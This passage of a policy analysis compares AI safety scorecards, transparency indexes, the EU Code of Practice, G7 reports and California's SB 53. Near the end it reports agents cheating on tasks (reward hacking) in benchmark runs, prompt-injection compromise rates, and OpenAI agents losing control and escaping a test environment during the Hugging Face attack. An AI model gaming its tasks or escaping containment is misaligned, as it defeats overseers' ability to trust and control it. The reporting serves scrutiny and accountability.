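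| Company | Late 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | – | – | Probably | Yes |
| Meta | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |
| xAI | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek | – | – | Probably not | No |
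| Mistral | – | – | Not graded | No |

The last column comes from the institute's 2026 report, which notes that xAI failed to answer "for the first time since the first edition". That most likely means xAI had answered all three earlier surveys. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered the survey for the winter edition, including every American company except Meta. The only non-American company to answer was probably Z.ai, which had told the institute about its safety plans by then. A dash means neither account reports whether the company answered, and some of these companies were not yet in the index.

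Tegmark told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that their participation now "shows that they care". Interest has probably grown since 2024. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's own press release, presented it as a first in December 2025 that five companies had answered the survey. The number has not risen since, as Meta joined but xAI dropped out. The share of companies answering fell from 63% to 56% because the institute added Mistral.

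Answering a survey question can expose a company to criticism it would have avoided by leaving the question blank. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of its models relates to its internal use of them, and it revealed that some of this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers then recommended that it assess the risks earlier. Companies can also skip some questions, as Z.ai did with those on whistleblowing.

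The survey also collects companies' claims about compliance, which outsiders could not otherwise see and the institute cannot verify. Anthropic told the institute that it had substantially implemented its safety framework, meaning that most of the policies and safeguards were operating. The institute lists Meta's framework the same way, but OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as still in progress. Reviewers gave Meta's framework a C- and OpenAI's a C+, so Meta may have made weaker promises than OpenAI but carried out more of them.

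### Meta and xAI after the same grade

Meta and xAI both received a D in December 2025, when xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later Meta, which had answered the survey, ranked fourth with a D+, while xAI, which had stopped answering, ranked seventh with an F. These results suggest that a poor grade alone is not enough to make a company improve.

Meta's score improved less than its rise in the ranking suggests. If the winter edition rounded in the same way, a D covered scores from 1.0 to just under 1.3, so Meta's score rose by at most about 0.3 and possibly by almost nothing. Z.ai and xAI, which had ranked above Meta, both fell below 1.0, so Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

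Still, Meta changed some of its practices. It issued a second version of its safety framework on 7 April 2026, with more detail on how it identifies risks. In it, Meta promised to publish a safety report with each major release and a description of how it intends its models to behave. The reviewers also noticed more testing and credited Meta with rewarding outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But they found that Meta had retreated from its promise to pause.

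Meta's framework came four months after its D, but the grade may not have prompted it. California's law requiring such frameworks had taken effect in January, and reviewers linked Meta's new attitude to a change in its leadership. Meta does not appear to have cited the index as a reason. The index more plausibly influenced Meta's decision to answer the survey, since being named as the only American company that refused was embarrassing and filling in a form was an easy remedy.

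Much of the reviewers' criticism of xAI was unrelated to whether it answered the survey. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, described "gaping holes" in its testing, and criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of children and to digitally undress people in photographs.

But not answering the survey may have lowered xAI's grade a little. The institute's evidence sheet dates xAI's latest framework to August 2025, although xAI had issued a version dated 30 December, well before the cut-off. A survey answer might have corrected this. If the newer version had raised xAI's framework grade by a full letter, its total score would have risen to 0.82, a D-, and it would still have ranked seventh, behind Alibaba.

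Between the two editions, the institute also brought in a new reviewer and added two indicators to the 35 it kept. The new indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use, are both in the current harms domain. That domain's score would have had to drop by about 2.1 points, or two full letter grades, to explain xAI's whole fall of at least 0.35. Adding two indicators to a domain that now has nine could hardly cause such a drop unless there were real incidents to record.

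xAI does not appear to have explained why it stopped answering. It may have decided that cooperation had brought it nothing but a D, or it may have had nobody free to do the work. Either way, a low grade did not keep it in the survey. If other weak companies react as xAI did, the institute will know least about the companies that worry it most.

### Whistleblowing policies

The most specific change that followed an edition was Anthropic's publication of a whistleblowing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the evidence for the winter edition, recorded that OpenAI had a public policy and Anthropic did not. In its survey answers, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic wrote, "We expect to share more publicly in the near future." The edition came out on 2 December. Anthropic had published a policy by 18 December, according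 to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The initiative calls the policy partial because it covers only reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic cannot have got the idea from the grade, since it had described its plan before the grade appeared. It might have got the idea from the survey question, or it might already have been working on the policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports on the preparations but does not establish which happened.

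Anthropic was also under pressure from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report risks at AI companies. The nonprofit had been running its own campaign, *Publish your whistleblowing policies*. It also helped the institute research this part of the index, so the two efforts are hard to separate. One unnamed company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

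California's new law, SB 53, took effect two weeks after Anthropic published its policy. The law protects staff who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. That could explain why Anthropic was working on its policy in December, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic made the policy public, because the institute mentions no duty to publish in its summary of the law. The EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, may better explain the publication, since it lists posting such a policy on the company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The index was probably one influence among several, and perhaps not the largest.

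OpenAI's policy is even harder to credit to the index, because the institute links to a copy from October 2024, before the first edition. Earlier that year, The Information reports, OpenAI got into trouble over a rule that departing staff would lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. xAI also became more open after a scandal. It began publishing Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, after unauthorised changes to them led Grok to censor political content and, months later, to make racially charged statements.

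Google is a better example of the survey prompting a company to disclose more. Tegmark told Kulp that companies had improved over time, citing Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy. By July 2026 Google DeepMind still had not published a policy of its own, but it had described its rules in reply to the survey's questions. The institute used those answers to score the quality of the rules at 5.6 out of 10, slightly above the 5.4 it gave OpenAI's published policy. This disclosure doesn't show whether Google's staff are better protected as a result.

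No company appears to have said that it changed a safety practice because of the index.

### Objections to the grades

The grades rest on private judgement, which is a fair criticism. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how much the reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues did publish how often their two scorers agreed on the White House commitments. If, for example, three reviewers graded a domain and one raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, OpenAI's total would rise by 0.06 and its overall grade would go from C to C+. One reviewer can therefore change a company's letter grade but not the broad order, since Google DeepMind would have to lose more than four full letters, spread over the six domains, to fall level with Meta. The institute publishes the evidence it gives the reviewers, so critics can regrade the companies.

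A more specific problem is that a company can earn credit for agreeing with the institute's politics. In October 2025 the institute gathered signatures for a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists agree that it can be controlled. One of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. The institute has also drafted the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems.

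This credit seems to make little difference to a company's grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement, but the company got a D for information sharing, the same as Alibaba, where nobody signed. The reviewers are also outside experts who volunteer their time. But the institute chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence, and the institute would be easier to trust if it dropped this indicator.

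Another worry is that the index rewards companies for disclosure rather than safety. The institute accepts much of this, saying that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights because they rarely disclose this. The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing. Leaving out that domain would not change the order of the nine companies, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba, which are almost tied. This only partly answers the worry, because most of the other domains also depend on what companies publish.

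The current harms domain depends on it least, since it includes benchmark tests that outsiders run on the models. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this domain and Meta got a D-, although Meta ranks above both overall. The reviewers also had reasons beyond the benchmarks, including a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, and they warned that good benchmark results show little more than "basic functionality". Even so, the result suggests Meta owes its higher overall rank partly to better documentation. Chinese companies tend to publish fewer voluntary commitments because they rely on state rules and standards instead. The institute now gives reviewers a guide to those rules to reduce the resulting bias.

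Mistral's complaint that the method penalises companies that release their models openly has some basis. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is hard once anyone can download the model. But Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that xAI, which he counts as closed, scores close to DeepSeek, which is open. Tegmark told him the top three might lead because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest, but declined to guess which. Releasing models openly also does not explain why Mistral has still not published the safety framework it promised under the Seoul commitments.

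One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered all ranked above the four that did not. If a reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to a company's total. That would have raised xAI's F to a D- and is more than enough to account for Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba, but it is far too little to explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI.

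Answers probably help companies more by filling gaps in other indicators, where missing information earns zero, as they did for Google's whistleblowing rules. The institute can reply that a company willing to answer hard questions deserves credit for openness. But because answering raises the grade, the link between high grades and participation is poor evidence that safer companies are more willing to take part. Publishing a second set of scores without the survey indicator would remove the direct effect of answering on grades.

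### AI Lab Watch

A scorecard can also stop being updated. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who found the companies' White House bug bounties weak, runs a similar scorecard called AI Lab Watch. As of July 2026, he had last updated it on 15 September 2025, according to the institute. Its clearest influence has been on the institute's own index, which uses its record of companies' technical safety research as evidence for the existential safety grades. The institute has to add any research published since the last update.

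## The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Gender Shades audit: what repeated scoring changed

Scoring the same companies more than once can show whether they have changed, if the questions stay the same. A Stanford-led team has published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that companies build other products on. Each developer can earn up to 100 points, one for each kind of information it discloses about its main model, such as the sources of its training data, the energy used in training, and how it enforces its rules for users. Points depend only on disclosure, so a developer that reports high energy use earns the same point as one that reports low use.

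*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) compares the first two editions of the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds the third.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 of 19 contacted | 13 of 23 contacted |
| Developers that submitted their own report | None (not requested) | 14 | 7 |
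| How the researchers got their information | They searched public sources, and companies could contest the scores | Companies' reports, followed by discussions with them | Companies' reports, plus the researchers' own search for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

### The rise in 2024

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition. The eight developers that appeared in both editions all improved, by 19 points on average, so little of the 21-point rise in the overall average came from new questions or new companies.

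The new way of gathering information explains much more of the change in scores. In 2023 a company lost a point if the researchers failed to find something it had published. In 2024 companies could point the researchers to the document or disclose the information for the first time. On average, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 points to 75. The researchers assessed Jurassic-2 both times, so the company had become more open about a model it had already built. OpenAI, which they assessed on GPT-4 both times, gained one point.

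This is fairly good evidence that the index caused some disclosure, because the companies wrote these reports at the researchers' request. Wan and colleagues add that companies set up internal processes to prepare the reports. But some of the new information was easy to give. For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. Bommasani and colleagues found very little progress on harder matters, such as giving outsiders access to training data or publishing tests of whether safeguards work.

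### The fall in 2025

The 2025 edition changed the questions, the companies and the source of much of the information. Wan and colleagues added indicators on how companies acquire data, monitor their models and track how people use them. For instance, a developer now had to name its top five sources for each type of training data. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore lose points.

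Four of the 13 companies were new to the index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Judging from the published scores and group averages, these four averaged about 22 points, while the nine that had also taken part in 2024 averaged about 49. The newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The 2024 average also included five developers that the 2025 edition did not score, so the other half isn't a like-for-like decline either.

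Individual companies' results are more informative. Meta lost 29 points, half its score, although it submitted its own report. Mistral lost 37 points, more than two-thirds of its score, but it had stopped reporting, so its drop reflects both less cooperation and different indicators. OpenAI (14), Google (6), Anthropic (5) and Amazon (2) lost fewer points, and the change of indicators could explain the smallest losses.

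AI21 Labs made the clearest retreat. In 2024 it disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it disclosed none of them, although the question stayed much the same. Its 2025 score was still 66, up from 25 in 2023. A company can disclose information once, when researchers ask for it, and not disclose it again for its next model.

IBM's 95 points show that a company can answer nearly all the new questions, but its rivals may have more to lose by answering them. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may demand documentation that ordinary chatbot users never ask for. If so, those companies have a commercial reason to be open, independent of the index.

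The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one. If so, an index would have limited influence on them, because they would stop improving once another company was clearly worse. But they also have similar products and secrets to protect, so they might have disclosed similar amounts without any index.

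Signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about areas such as usage policies. The difference may be a selection effect.

### Companies that did not report

Five of the 19 developers contacted in 2024 submitted no report: 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. The researchers left them out of the results. Cohere and Inflection, which had received scores in 2023, avoided a second score by not reporting. Leaving out companies that don't report also makes the industry look more open than it is.

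In 2025 the researchers scored six companies that had submitted no report: Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic and Mistral had reported in 2024. xAI had now failed to report twice, and it shared the lowest score, 14, with Midjourney. But ten of the 23 companies contacted still received no score, so many could still stay out. Microsoft and Stability AI, which had both reported in 2024, were also missing from the results, though not necessarily because they refused. Some developers had changed so much that they may no longer have belonged in the index. Aleph Alpha, a German company that reported in 2024, had changed its business model.

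A company that turns down one scorer may cooperate with another. Anthropic and xAI both answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in late 2025, but neither submitted a report to the transparency index that year. Unlike the survey, the index covers training data and computing power in detail, and companies have commercial reasons to keep that information secret.

Companies may also have legal reasons to disclose less. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that expects more lawsuits has good reason not to list its sources. Anthropic is not known to have given this reason for not reporting, and its decision does not seem to have lowered its score much. It still scored higher than OpenAI, which did report, and disclosed enough to earn almost every point OpenAI earned.

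### Gender Shades: companies that were named and companies that were not

The transparency index has no comparison group of similar companies that weren't scored, but Bommasani and colleagues drew on an older pair of audits that had one. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, a test of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, which gave a good mix of women and men with darker and lighter skin.

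In 2017, "Gender Shades" tested facial analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. All three products misidentified the gender of lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The researchers told the companies what they had found, then published the results with the companies' names.

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in 2019. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

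| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The average for the three named companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in 2018, close to the named companies' average a year earlier. If face-analysis software had been improving everywhere, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too.

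This is close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers divide similar subjects into groups. The main gap is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have started out much worse and improved just as much. But to match the named companies' average improvement of 22.5 percentage points, they would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, almost the same as a coin toss. A worse starting point therefore probably explains only part of the difference.

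Five companies is a small sample, and the named ones did not respond equally. IBM's error rate of 17.0% in 2018 was closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not choose the companies at random, so those they named may have been more ready to improve for other reasons. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when the audit came out, which may have helped the findings reach the right people there. News coverage and worried customers probably added pressure, although much of that followed from the audit. Since both tests used the same photographs, a company could have tuned its software to do well on them without improving as much on other photographs.

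The fault was also cheap to fix. A company could collect more photographs of darker-skinned women, retrain its software and sell a more accurate product without having to delay a launch or give up customers to a rival. Pausing a frontier model may require an AI developer to do both, so the same publicity may have much less effect.

The evidence on companies outside a scheme is discouraging. Naming some companies in the first audit apparently did little to improve the others, even though the remedy was cheap. Amazon and Kairos could read the audit and easily run its test on their own software, but about six months after publication they still made the kind of mistakes for which the researchers had criticised their competitors.

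These results are now eight years old and concern a single, easily measured fault, which is how often software mistakes a woman for a man. Testers cannot count a frontier model's contributions to catastrophe in the same way, because no such catastrophe has happened. The audits are better evidence that companies fix visible defects when someone publishes them than that they will accept burdensome limits on what they build.

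### Gray Swan's tracker of model behaviour

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It resembles Gender Shades more than the transparency index because it scores how products behave. Gray Swan runs its own tests on new models and publishes the results. At launch, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The tests cover misuse, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and how AI agents behave while carrying out tasks for users.

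One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. iAfrica, summarising a TechCrunch report, gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. A single grade for a company would hide such differences between models it sells at the same time.

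Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Both companies signed the White House accord in September, so signing does little to predict how a company's models do on this test.

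Low rates need careful reading. On the chemical weapons benchmark, attackers had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would succeed about half the time:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from failures or keep repeating a hopeless method. But iAfrica reports that the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

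To improve these scores, a company has to change the model or its safeguards, or replace the model with a better one. Publishing an existing policy or answering a questionnaire has no effect. Gray Swan can score a company that stays silent, as long as it can get access to the company's models, so the tracker is more useful than a survey for assessing companies that have signed no commitments. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, a protection that the fixed set of photographs in Gender Shades lacked.

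A company could still train its models to do well on this type of test without making them safer in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to learn much about other settings from such results (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The tracker also covers only part of what companies have promised, so a developer could rank first while protecting its model weights badly or using a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has tested it.

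Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", but the tracker is too new to show whether it will. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate can't be an effect of the tracker, since Gray Swan dates the model to 17 November. Comparing later releases with these results would give a before-and-after record but, as with the transparency index, no comparison group.

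Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, according to iAfrica. But it earns money from the industry it scores. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its security products. It also reports a $40 million funding round whose investors include Samsung Next, the venture arm of a company that signed the Seoul commitments. Leading AI developers contributed to the prizes in a recent competition on Arena, the platform where Gray Swan collects the attacks it uses in its tests. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

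Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI's first place for reward hacking is not evidence of favouritism, and Nvidia's poor results suggest that working with Gray Swan does not secure a good score. Keeping the test questions private stops developers from gaming the benchmarks, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

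## The EU Code of Practice and the G7 reports: public lists, refusals and legal force

Governments also publish lists of participants in their schemes, and a company may care more about being absent from a regulator's list than about a low grade from a nonprofit. The European Commission lists the signatories of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies meet their duties under EU law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, publishes reports that AI companies write for a scheme set up by the G7 group of large economies, though no law requires them to do so.

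### What signing the EU Code changes

The Code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, are for every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code, and they have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

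Lawyers describe this benefit differently. *AI Act*, a guide by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, says that signatories should enjoy a presumption of compliance, but Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* warns that following the Code does not guarantee compliance. A cautious company would plan as if there were no guarantee.

Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties as those that do, because the Code creates no duties of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Act requires every provider to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.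 Companies that don't sign have to find their own way of proving that they do all this, and UGGC Avocats adds that the Commission has announced stricter checks for them.

Those checks are a real version of the penalty for outsiders in the invented example of a company deciding whether to join a pledge. They were only a threat until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, order corrections and impose fines. The Act sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Help Net Security gives the same maximum for breaking the Act's labelling rules, which also took effect on 2 August. The rules for general-purpose models become enforceable for older ones only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*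 (2025).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, takes the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be meeting its three chapters in another way. Companies with the most advanced models got extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. But Uuk (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism that enforcement is too slow and has too few resources. The AI Office is not known to have fined any provider.

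### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories and one partial one.

| Position | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters, and had also signed the Seoul commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed all three chapters, but not the Seoul commitments | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
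| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |
| Not on the list (selected companies) | Alibaba, Apple, DeepSeek, Meta, Nvidia, Z.ai |

The list has become shorter since 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported some 26 signatories. The Commission gives no reason for the difference. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, all of which Kroet named, are still listed, so most of the missing signatories are probably smaller organisations.

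More than 180 organisations have signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. The two codes are easy to confuse, but a signature on the labelling code doesn't show how a company handles dangerous models. Companies have to do much less to label content than to manage severe risks, and labelling was the promise on which the White House signatories scored best.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the general-purpose Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission says that signing increases legal certainty, and the Code says that it creates no new obligations. But Kaplan's objection has some merit. The Act states its duties in general terms and the Code turns them into detailed practices, so a company that signs has less room to argue for a looser interpretation.

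xAI objected to only part of the Code. It signed the safety chapter but said that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This fits its record elsewhere, since it shared the lowest score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers training data in detail. Signing the safety chapter did not lead to good marks for safety either, and a year later xAI received an F in the AI Safety Index.

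No leading Chinese developer is on the list, and none is known to have given a reason. The Act covers them too if they put their models on the EU market, even free of charge. Alibaba and DeepSeek have signed China's domestic pledge, so they are willing to make some public promises about safety. They may see little to gain from signing the EU code, or may not want a foreign regulator to supervise them more closely than the law requires.

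Being named as outsiders does not seem to have changed any of these companies' decisions. More than a year after the first list, Meta and the Chinese developers had still not signed, and xAI had not added the other two chapters. But this is a fairly weak test of public pressure. The Commission names only the companies that sign, so journalists have to point out who is missing. A company that stays out can also reply, correctly, that it must obey the Act anyway. And the September list appeared only about two weeks after the first requests for information, so outsiders had hardly any time to find out whether stricter checks were worth avoiding.

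### The G7 reports

The G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025, the OECD launched a system for companies to report how they follow the code's 11 actions. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves, label content and research safety, among other subjects, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD publishes the answers in full and invites companies to update them every year.

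Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that promised at the launch to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese. The OECD published reports from 19 organisations that April (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). The first round eventually produced 25 reports (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). The OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in June 2026 and asked for reports by 1 September, but it does not appear to have announced how many it received.

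Some of the 25 reports came from advisory, research and educational institutions rather than AI developers, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The new version also invites companies that only use or supply AI systems, so more reports in the second round would not necessarily mean that more developers had taken part.

Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers were not among the 13 companies on the G7 launch list, and Zawya's partial list of those that reported includes none of them. Of the six American companies on the launch list, all but Salesforce build leading models, and those five later signed the whole EU Code. The launch list came out five months before the Code, so a reader could have used it to guess several of the Code's main signatories. Both lists seem to do more to record which companies already cooperate with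 governments than to bring in new ones.

Nobody appears to check whether the reports are true. The OECD stresses that being listed is not an endorsement or certification, and its guidance adds that taking part does not count as complying with any other framework. Its analysis of the first round, as Zawya summarises it, found developers taking "significant steps" to make their systems more secure, but a single round of self-descriptions can't show that anyone's practices improved. Companies told the organisers that preparing a report had helped them internally, according to *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. This is plausible, but it comes only from companies that chose to report.

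The G7 reports are also less useful than the AI Safety Index for comparing companies, because the OECD gives no grades. A journalist who wanted to know which company handled risks worst would have to read all 25 reports and decide which claims to believe.

### How a state law makes a framework binding

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives published promises legal force without dictating most of what they contain. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, a large frontier developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework. If it does not follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also bans misleading statements about compliance.

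According to the law firm O'Melveny, a developer must also publish a report whenever it deploys a new or substantially changed frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks in that report, and must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services its assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

Before the bill passed, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and protected statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Another amendment made the assessments of internal use confidential, so officials receive information that outside scorers can't see. A company could therefore manage the risks of internal use badly for years without any effect on its public grade.

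New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same general approach. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News, so no company can have broken it yet. No company is known to have been penalized under the Illinois measure either.

### Alleged breaches by OpenAI

In the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it had complied, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Its defence depended on whether the model could work independently for long periods, which OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

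A second accusation, in September, concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. In the framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, for GPT-5.6 itself or for GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not assess loss of control.

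OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. Its defence looks weaker here than in February, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier. But the possible fine is small, at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier separately. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. For companies of that size, bad publicity and the cost of an investigation probably matter more than the fine.

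California did act against OpenAI, but over the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

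California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

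Bonta may have relied on older laws because SB 53 did not cover the attack well. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. But it proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, under which a model would have to be able to get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. An incident in which an agent escaped its test environment but only contacted an outside chatbot would probably not count.

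If the suit succeeds, it could affect older pledges too. A company that falsely tells customers it has kept a voluntary promise may be liable under ordinary laws against deceiving the public, which existed before SB 53. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company's statements were misleading.

### Did the laws or the scorecards produce the fuller frameworks?

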